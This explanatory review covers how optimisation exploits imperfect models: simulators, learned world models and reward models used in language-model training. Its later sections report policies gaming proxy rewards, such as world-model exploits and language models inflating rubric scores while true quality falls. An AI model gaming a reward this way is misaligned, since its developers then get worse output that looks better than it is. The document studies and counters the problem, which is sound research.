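Stretching a large checkerboard evenly shows the size of the error. Each interior corner joins two diagonally opposite solid squares. Both squares are stretched by the same amount, so they pull on the corner with equal and opposite forces, and it does not shift. Each solid square therefore resists stretching as it would in a solid sheet. Since half the squares are solid, the simulated checkerboard has exactly half the stiffness of the solid sheet.

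A real sheet that is half empty and equally stiff in every direction can be at most a quarter as stiff as a solid one. The simulated checkerboard is twice as stiff as that limit, while a real checkerboard has practically no stiffness. The simulated checkerboard is also stiffer than a sheet of half-dense squares, which uses the same amount of material. Optimisers usually penalise half-dense squares to force a choice between solid and empty, and a common setting gives them only an eighth of the full stiffness.

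Making the squares smaller doesn't solve the problem, because the optimiser then produces a finer checkerboard with the same false stiffness. Elements with additional points along their edges do help, because they can represent how the material deforms near a corner. Many programs instead use a filter that averages each square with its neighbours, so that the design cannot alternate from one square to the next. This prevents the optimiser from exploiting the simulator's error, although the error remains.

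The simulator had no training data, so a mismatch between the input and the training data cannot explain this failure. Its simplification works well for the shapes that engineers normally draw but fails badly on a pattern that few would draw. The optimiser finds that pattern because the error overstates its performance.

### A circuit that worked only on the real chip

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit directly on a chip whose circuits a computer can rewire. The algorithm configured a patch of 10 by 10 cells to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. Thompson gave the circuit no clock, the regular signal that digital circuits normally use to measure time. The computer loaded every candidate onto the real chip and scored it by the chip's output.

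After several thousand generations the circuit did the task reliably. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. These cells probably affected the others through the shared power supply or electrical interference between neighbouring parts. A digital model of the chip describes only logic and wiring, so it would predict that these cells did nothing.

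A search on a digital model would therefore have missed this circuit. The checkerboard is the opposite case, because it worked only in its model.

Thompson's circuit also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip. It had adapted to the particular cells it evolved on, much as Alyosha's *Castlevania III* run depended on one console and cartridge. The search succeeded if the target was those cells, but if the target was any chip of that type, even the real chip was only an approximate model of it, and the circuit exploited that chip's quirks.

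### Proteins that failed in the laboratory

Designers of drugs and proteins often have to use a fixed surrogate because laboratory tests are slow and expensive, as Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*. In 2022, researchers at the University of Washington designed new proteins using AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Their program started from random sequences and made small changes, mostly keeping those that raised AlphaFold2's confidence that the protein would fold into a well-defined shape. The final sequences scored very well, but when the researchers used bacteria to produce the proteins, most did not dissolve, which made them useless. The search had probably found sequences that AlphaFold2 scored higher than their real chemistry justified.

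The researchers kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences, using a second network, ProteinMPNN, to generate a new one for each shape. ProteinMPNN had learned from known proteins which amino acids tend to occur in which surroundings, and the search had not optimised against it. About three quarters of the 96 new proteins they tested were soluble, and the measured structures of several closely matched the designs. The predicted shapes had been sound, and the error was in the original sequences, which the search had been free to adjust.

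Other remedies are meant to prevent such errors during the search. Yao and colleagues train a "critic" to distinguish the search's proposals from the designs in the original data. The search then favours designs that the critic rates at least as typical of the data as the average example, and the program adjusts the strength of this restriction as it runs. On benchmark tasks, their method had an average rank of 3.8 for its single best design, compared with 5.5 for the next best method, though it did not come first on every task.

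Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, change how the surrogate is trained. Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. Their method makes small random changes to the weights and measures how often the predictions change by more than a set amount. It then trains the network to be less sensitive to such changes, which makes extreme predictions on unfamiliar designs less likely.

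### When surrogate-based design succeeds

The failure rates in these studies are not typical of engineering. Researchers who propose a new method tend to choose problems on which a simple method does badly, and they often compare their method with a surrogate that nobody corrects during the search. Engineers use surrogates routinely. In their review *Data-Centric Engineering*, Pan, Mason and Matar (2021) warn that surrogates can create false optima, but they also report wide use of efficient global optimisation, which corrects the surrogate with a new simulation at every step.

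Checking only at the end is less effective. In the airfoil study, the researchers ran the full simulation on all the designs in the last round of each search and picked the best one. Without the uncertainty penalty, this raised the average reduction in drag from 12.7 to 15.3 counts for A1, from 16.0 to 17.9 for A2 and from 65.4 to 69.9 for A3. The gains were small because the final check could choose only among the designs the search had produced, and the surrogate's errors had already led the whole group to the wrong region.

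Xue and colleagues obtained much better results by running the full solver on one tile in each round of the search, without refitting the network. The candidates moved towards tiles that the solver had confirmed as good. If two rounds passed without an improvement, they moved towards tiles on which the network was uncertain, until the solver found a better one. The success rate was 100 per cent for band-pass and between 45 and 52 per cent for band-stop, depending on the measure of uncertainty. The faster version took 158 seconds per search, about a ninth of the time needed to run the solver on every tile.

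That version measured uncertainty with a law of physics. The electromagnetic field must be continuous across the metal sheet, so the transmitted wave must equal the incoming wave plus the reflected one. In units of the incoming wave, T = 1 + R. If the network predicts a T of 0.7 and an R of −0.2, at least one of them must be wrong, because 1 − 0.2 is 0.8. On held-out tiles, the size of this discrepancy had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.75 with the network's actual error. The test needs no simulation, but a prediction can satisfy the equation and still be wrong, as it would be if the network predicted 0.7 and −0.3 when the true values were 0.5 and −0.5.

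A fixed surrogate can also work well if the search stays close to the data. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) designed laser pulses that compress a fuel pellet until its atoms fuse. They trained a surrogate on simulations from a set of one million, many of them small variations on pulses that already worked well. The surrogate's average error was 1.4 per cent. They then trained a generator to propose pulses, using the fixed surrogate to evaluate them. The generator first learned to imitate existing pulses, because its early proposals would otherwise have been unlike anything in the surrogate's training data.

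To improve a pulse, the researchers generated 20 candidates and chose the one with the highest predicted energy yield. They considered only candidates that used no more laser energy than the original and had a similar pattern of frequencies. They did this for 60 pulses that were already good and ran the chosen replacements on the original simulator. The yield rose by 17.74 per cent on average, and 86 per cent of the new pulses exceeded the goal of a 10 per cent improvement.

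When the same researchers optimised 12 pulse settings directly against a surrogate, the search often went outside the range of the training data. The results missed the requested outcomes by 10 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the generator. Some of that difference arose because 12 settings cannot describe a pulse in full detail.

The original simulator is also an approximation, since it treats the collapse of the pellet as one-dimensional. To bring their models closer to reality, the researchers retrained them on part of the 300 laser shots on record, and the surrogate's error on the remaining shots was 8 per cent. Nobody has yet tested the new pulses in an experiment. In earlier work at the OMEGA laser in Rochester, researchers corrected their predictions using statistical models fitted to the results of past shots. They designed new shots with these models and tripled the fusion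 yield.

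## Learned world models: plans that work only in the model

An agent can use a world model to plan, by predicting the results of many action sequences and carrying out the most promising one. It can also train in the model, by playing imagined episodes and adjusting its policy towards actions with a high predicted reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that a prediction error during planning can spoil the agent's next actions, while an error during imagined training changes the policy itself and carries over into later behaviour.

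Trial and error in the real environment corrects an agent's mistakes. If the agent tries to run through a wall, it hits the wall, earns nothing and gradually stops trying. But if a world model wrongly predicts that the agent will pass through, the same error rewards every attempt, and more training in the model makes the behaviour more common.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an imperfect world model almost always misranks some pair of policies if the set of policies is large enough. It doesn't prove that an agent will find such a pair, which has to be tested by experiment.

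### The monsters that stopped firing

In a well-known early experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a shooting game. The agent has to dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. A second network took those numbers and the agent's action and predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a policy with only 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the predicted game.

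Besides putting out fireballs, the agent found movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some imagined games. The policy also received the second network's internal memory as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see the game engine's memory, which makes it easier to find ways to manipulate the game.

The second network predicts a range of possible outcomes and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The table shows the average scores and their spread.

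| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scored 210 ± 108 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58. At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored close to the maximum in the model but slightly below the random policy in the real game. That small gap could be chance, but the agents had clearly learned nothing useful.

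At a temperature of 0.10, the agent did not need an exploit. The network represents "the monster fires" and "the monster does not fire" as separate outcomes, and with so little randomness it never produced the first, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have scored near the maximum, so the scores gave the evolutionary algorithm no basis for selecting one that dodged.

More randomness brought the fireballs back and made exploits less reliable. A movement that puts out a fireball only when the model responds in one particular way will often fail once the responses vary, so dodging becomes the better strategy. With randomness set to 1.15, the game was harder in the model than in reality, and the agent scored higher in reality. At 1.30, the game in the model was so hard that the agent learned less, although its real scores were more consistent.

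The temperatures with the highest scores in the model had the worst results in the real game, so the researchers could not have used the model's scores to choose one. They found the best setting by playing the real game.

### Planning with the cross-entropy method

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) looks for the same problem in planning. It tests *latent* world models, which predict a compact numerical description of each future picture instead of the picture itself. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and a plan's score is the distance between the description of that picture and the description the model predicts for the end of the plan. Lower scores are better.

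Their main planner uses the *cross-entropy method*. It draws 300 random action sequences, sampling each action from its own bell curve, and uses the model to estimate the cost of each sequence. It then adjusts the centres and widths of the curves to match the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, and repeats the process with the updated curves. After 30 rounds, the planner uses the centres of the curves as the plan.

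The method examines only 9,000 sequences, but each round starts from the best of the previous round, so the n-fold limit on best-of-n selection does not apply.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to move between two rooms through a door. Tian and colleagues ran a planner on 148 such problems and tested its current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. The planner had a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point in the first 30 rounds, but for only 58 at round 30.

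The researchers repeated the test with other tasks, two more world models and a second planner, MPPI, which averages all the candidates and gives more weight to those with better scores. The table shows how many problems each combination solved after at least one round, and how many of those its final plan failed to solve.

| Task | World model | Planner | Share lost | Lost by the end | Solved at some round |
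|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 | 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 | 122 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 | 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 | 110 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 | 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 | 152 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 | 104 |
| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 | 178 |
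| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 | 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 | 185 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 | 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 | 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 | 50 |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. Some of the lost problems may have been solved early by luck, because a search gets up to 30 tries at each one. But luck cannot explain why the overall success rate on Wall fell from 56 to 39 per cent.

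Another measurement suggests why longer searches went wrong. The researchers carried out 50 candidate plans from the same round on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost also appeared in the true cost, but by round 20 only 44 per cent did, so more than half of the difference the planner was selecting on was model error. The share probably fell because the early rounds had already removed the plainly bad plans, and the remaining ones differed less in quality.

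### Where the error on Wall came from

Tian and colleagues traced DINO-WM's failures on Wall to its training data. In the recorded pictures, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action causes, and the planner chose actions that were too large.

The model's held-out accuracy looked normal, presumably because the held-out data contained the same mistake. When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the final success rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent and the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 per cent.

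This makes Wall an unusually bad case, and it accounts for four of the seven combinations with serious losses. The other three use LeWM on tasks where nobody has reported a labelling mistake. In one of them, a robot arm moves a cube, and the planner often ended by dropping it in the wrong place.

### Why the bad plans look normal

The model's predicted cost is a poor guide to which plans will fail. If someone picked one failing plan and one working plan at random and guessed that the one with the higher predicted cost was the failing one, they would be right 51 per cent of the time on Wall, hardly better than a coin toss, and 55 per cent of the time on Cube, the task with the robot arm.

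Novelty scores, which measure how much something differs from the training data, did little better. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example gave 47 per cent on Wall and 46 per cent on Cube. The best of several other novelty scores gave 56 per cent on Wall and 63 per cent on Cube.

These scores fail because they evaluate the predicted states, which the search has already selected for looking like the goal. A picture of an agent standing at its goal is ordinary. The error is in the prediction that these actions lead there, and it can't be detected from the final state alone.

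Limiting the actions to the range in the training data works only when the bad plans contain actions outside that range. On Wall, the limit cut the share of lost problems from 52 to 37 per cent and raised final success from 39 to 52 per cent. On Cube, where only 3 per cent of actions were outside the range, the share of lost problems stayed at 16 per cent. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. The limit slightly lowered final success on Cube and on TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door.

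### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues instead test whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. They train a small second network on the recorded data to infer the agent's action from two consecutive states. During planning, this network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty for any mismatch with the planned actions. They call this the *round-trip check*.

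Suppose a plan includes a total push of 10 units, but the movement in the predicted states normally follows a push of 5. The mismatch is 5, and the penalty grows with its square. A plan that relies on the model mispredicting the effect of its actions will tend to have a large mismatch, even if its predicted final state looks perfect.

The check compares only the sum of each group of five actions, because these world models predict one state for every five actions. Five pushes of 1 unit and a single push of 5 can lead to the same place, so it is impossible to tell which happened from the states before and after. In TwoRoom, the network recovered the sums almost perfectly but did no better on individual actions than guessing their average. An earlier version compared individual actions, which penalises good plans as well as bad ones, and reached 64 per cent on Wall.

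With the round-trip check, final success on Wall rose from 39 to 76 per cent, close to the 82 per cent achieved by the model with corrected data. On Cube, it rose from 64 to 79 per cent. With MPPI, the check had its largest effect on Wall with JEPA-WM, where success rose from 56 to 94 per cent. On Reacher, where the effects of actions do not add up, success rose only from 37 to 41 per cent. The check added 0.2 to 3.1 per cent to planning time in the cases the researchers measured.

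The check can lower success where the planner was already sound. On PushT with JEPA-WM, success fell from 67 to 52 per cent, and on PointMaze from 100 to 92 per cent. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first running a planner on about 50 problems and carrying out its plan after every round, to see whether it starts to fail on problems it had solved.

The checking network is also an approximate model, and the planner searches against it too. When the researchers doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76 to 65 per cent, still far better than the 28 per cent without it. On Cube, the longer search did not reduce success.

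### Replanning, and failures with other causes

Many robots carry out only the first part of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which lets them correct some of the errors in a single plan. On Wall, the usual procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and then replans, and the cross-entropy method solved 88 per cent of the problems by its second plan even without the check. Benchmarks that report only success with replanning can therefore hide how often a single search goes wrong. Even with replanning, success on Cube was 70 per cent without the check and 81 per cent with it.

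*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little exploitation with another planner that replans at every step. On a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright, the predicted rewards were close to the actual ones. The paper attributes this to replanning and to planning only a short way ahead.

A plan can also fail without exploiting errors in the model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) shows that planning fails even with a perfect predictor if the goal lies beyond the last predicted state. Comparing that state with a distant goal may give the planner no useful guidance.

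*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines LeWM on TwoRoom, where planning reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. The paper traces the gap to the planner's objective, not to prediction errors. Among three versions of the model, the least accurate was the best at reaching distant goals. Showing that a planner exploited its model therefore requires evidence that the model predicted success, as well as a poor result in the real environment.

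### Short rollouts

Errors build up along a *rollout*, an imagined sequence of steps, because each prediction starts from the previous one. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) limited this by replacing a few long rollouts with many short ones, each starting from a state the agent had really visited.

The mathematical guarantee shows the benefit of short rollouts. Suppose rewards are at most 1 point per step, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the model's error is 0.01 per step. For complete imagined episodes, the allowance for model error is 198 points, so the guarantee is useless because no policy can earn more than 100. For rollouts of k steps, the allowance is 2k points, which is 2 points for a single step and 30 for 15 steps. Another part of the guarantee improves with longer rollouts, because the states in the data come from older policies and a short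 rollout stays close to those states.

In a simulated hopping task, gradually lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps gave the best results, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The model's predicted rewards closely followed the real ones, so the policy did not seem to be exploiting the model. Across all tasks, the model tended to underestimate real rewards, whereas exploitation would lead it to overestimate them. On a task with a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to reach a level that a leading model-free method reached after 3 million.

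Later work complicates the advice to keep rollouts short, because a short rollout can replace errors in the world model with errors in the estimate of later rewards. An agent that stops imagining after a few steps uses another learned network to estimate all the rewards that would follow, and this network tends to overrate unfamiliar actions. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the estimate keeps 95 per cent of its weight after a 5-step rollout but only 5 per cent after a 300-step one.

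Ni, Derman and colleagues used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), stopping each one when the model's estimated uncertainty grew too high. Their method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven. With short rollouts, it failed because it badly overestimated future rewards.

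### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

To estimate uncertainty, researchers often train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different starting points or samples of the data. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce. Janner and colleagues let a randomly chosen network predict each step, so an exploit that works on only one network often fails.

Other methods use the disagreement for pessimism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula as

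adjusted reward = r − λu,

where r is the predicted reward, u is the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 3, while a familiar one has a predicted reward of 5 and no disagreement. With λ at 2, the unfamiliar action scores only 4, so the agent prefers the familiar one. A method called MOPO uses this kind of penalty, and a related one, MOReL, builds a pessimistic version of the environment in which leaving the known region is a bad choice.

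The penalty misses any error that all the networks share. Tian and colleagues tested such a penalty on Wall with the original network and four retrained ones. It raised success from 39 to 61 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the round-trip check. If all five networks learned from the same mislabelled positions, they would often have agreed on the wrong answer, much as every SNES emulator once locked up at the same point in *Speedy Gonzales*.

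Pessimism can also keep an agent from a better option. Ni and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first, which pays out half the time, and the networks disagree about ten times as much on the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time. An agent with no penalty can try the second machine briefly and keep whichever is better. Trying it is sensible when a wrong guess does little harm and the agent can learn from it, but riskier for a robot that might break something on its first attempt.

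### Retraining the model where the policy goes

Researchers can also correct a world model by collecting real data from the policy that is exploiting it. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tried this in a video game where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The policy trained only in 1,400-step episodes generated by the world model, and Kieto tested it in real games against the built-in opponent.

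With longer episodes and adjusted rewards, the policy won about a third of its real games from one side of the map. In two runs, further training repeatedly cut its wins from about 30 in 60 games to between zero and eight, within four to six updates. No measurement inside the model closely tracked these collapses, and the correlation between imagined reward and real wins, for example, was only 0.23. The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the model gave too much credit for safe activities and the reward penalised deaths.

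The model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on its original data, but in games played by the final policy it predicted 1.79 times the real number. Kieto then retrained it continuously on the policy's newest real games, which brought the ratio down to 1.16. Kieto also used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the version with the best record in real games, and dropped the penalty for deaths. With these changes, the policy won 421 of 600 fresh games, or 70 per cent.

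Kieto trained the same policy in the old model and in the retrained one, keeping both models fixed during training. The policy won 49 per cent of its real games after training in the old model and 58 per cent after training in the retrained one, so the better model accounts for only part of the total improvement. The policy also never won from the other side of the map, although the standard opponent never wins from there against itself either.

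The whole project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy. The optimizer's curse affected those choices even though the scores came from the real game. One early policy won 45 per cent of the games used for selection but only 34 per cent of new ones.

The same problem occurs in robotics with world models that generate video. *WoVR* (2026) describes generated videos that look plausible but show the robot succeeding when it would actually fail, so the policy is rewarded for the wrong movements. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot policy learned to move in front of a cube because the model got distances wrong. After the researchers refined the model using the policy's behaviour, the policy learned to grasp more precisely. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to limit the damage from model errors by giving less weight in training to actions whose predicted video seems unreliable.

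### Dreamer

The best-known agents that learn from imagined experience are the Dreamer series. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. Every agent found at least one during training, although by the end they found diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. DreamerV3's policy learned from imagined rollouts, but it kept playing the real game throughout training. If the policy exploited an error in the model, it would fail in the real game, and data from that failure would help correct the model. A related system, DayDreamer, did the same with physical robots.

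Dreamer 4 had no such correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play without letting it learn from the real game. They then tested it in 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game. It found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of them, which no agent had done before from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step towards diamonds, in 29 per cent of episodes, compared with 11 per cent for an agent that started from a large vision-language model and only imitated the recordings.

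Dreamer 4 differed from Ha and Schmidhuber's failed agents in several ways. Their world model was trained only on random play, while Dreamer 4's was trained on recordings of people making tools and mining, which the agent also needed to do. Each imagined rollout began from a real recording. The policy started as an imitation of human play, and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from that imitation.

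Two other choices probably helped. The researchers did not train the world model further on successful recordings, because this could have made it predict success too readily. The training method uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this method to balance different tasks, but it also prevents a wildly overrated outcome from counting more than a slightly overrated one.

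A person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but the model still has obvious faults. It keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves. An unconstrained agent might learn to wait for a stone to turn into a diamond. The KL penalty would discourage that strategy, because people rarely stand and stare at their inventory.

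## Reward models: what happens to true quality as the score is optimised

When a plan exploits a world model, the agent visibly fails in the real environment, but a person has to read and judge an answer to see the failure when it exploits a reward model. Collecting enough judgements to measure the damage is expensive, so most researchers who study it have used a substitute for human judges.

### From comparisons to a score

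A reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the differences between its scores match people's choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 3 points, it predicts 95 per cent.

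A developer can then optimise against the score by best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged, or by reinforcement learning, which changes it and usually includes a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality can rise and then fall under such methods too.

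### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of a human judge. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices.

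They then optimised a language model against each small model, tracking the small model's score as the proxy score and the gold model's score as the true score. They set the average true score before optimisation to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold model's scores to 1.

The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the true score well. For best-of-n it was

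R = d × (α − β × d),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d × (α − β × log d).

Here R is the average true score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The constants α and β differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. A larger α means optimisation brings more improvement, and a larger β means the losses offset it sooner. The second formula does not hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

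As an illustration, suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. With ten candidates, d is about 1.2 and the average true score is 0.83. The true score peaks at α²/(4β) = 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 candidates. With 22,000 candidates, d is 3 and the true score has fallen to 0.75. It returns to 0 at d = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first ten candidates, and the decline is slow because d grows slowly with n.

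Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original policy. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at about 0.9 when the KL divergence is 20 nats, and returns to 0 at about 150 nats. In the best-of-n example, the peak came at 4 nats. The researchers found a similar contrast in their data and concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true score.

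The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

### Size and data

True quality peaked higher with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size, so the whole benefit came from a smaller β. The researchers attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, so they interpret the smaller β as a steady gain in robustness.

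More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many new comparisons helped a lot.

A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. With a language model of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. This comparison covered only two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier and did not improve the true score at any given divergence.

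*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified setting, they prove that the average gain in true score is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + N))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, and N is the expected number of answers in the comparison data that are relevant to the prompt. If σ is 1, the data limit the gain to 3.7 points when N is 1,000 and to 5.3 points when N is a million. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. With an N of 1,000, a KL divergence above 6.9 nats does not raise the limit at all.

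The proof assumes that the true score of one answer gives no information about any other, so a policy can do no better than pick the best answer it has data on. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers, but the rule still fitted an experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest true score for each proxy. That score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in direct proportion to the data fitted badly.

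### Where true quality falls, levels off or keeps rising

Optimising an imperfect proxy can make true quality rise and then fall, but Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Wahi summarises, identify other possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Recent experiments have found several of these other curves.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. It checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, also graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in per cent, for three model sizes.

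| Parameters | Medical: peak | Medical: average of steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

The true score fell in all six cases, and much further on science than on medicine. In the largest model's medical run, the true score peaked at step 240, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same benchmark kept rising to 72 per cent.

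The decline can disappear with a better grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with either GPT-4o mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the grader. A panel of three leading models supplied the true score. Before training, the weaker grader agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while the stronger grader agreed on 92 per cent of both.

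With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Early in training on medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met, and this share later rose to 65 per cent. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, and the two scores rose together. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

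But an answer can score higher on a rubric and still be worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked strong judges to compare whole answers without a rubric. These judges tended to prefer the model from before training, even when the strong grader had supplied the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, reports that they did so on 78.4 per cent of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

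True quality kept rising in some experiments on creative writing too. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies with a form of DPO in which an AI judge compares pairs of new stories from the current policy. With a fifty times weaker constraint on how far the policy could move from its starting point, the peak true score rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Making the judge larger also helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

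### Accurate judges that train worse policies

The gold judge in that study was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. Raychev and colleagues trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the quick judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the quick judge reached a higher peak. By the end of training, policies had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 Elo points with quick judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point loss means the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak version to one from the final version about 68 per cent of the time. In another test, training with a reasoning judge whose held-out accuracy was 79.2 per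 cent produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge, whose accuracy was 82.3 per cent.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning judges led to very high true scores, while judges that did not reason led to the familiar fall in the true score.

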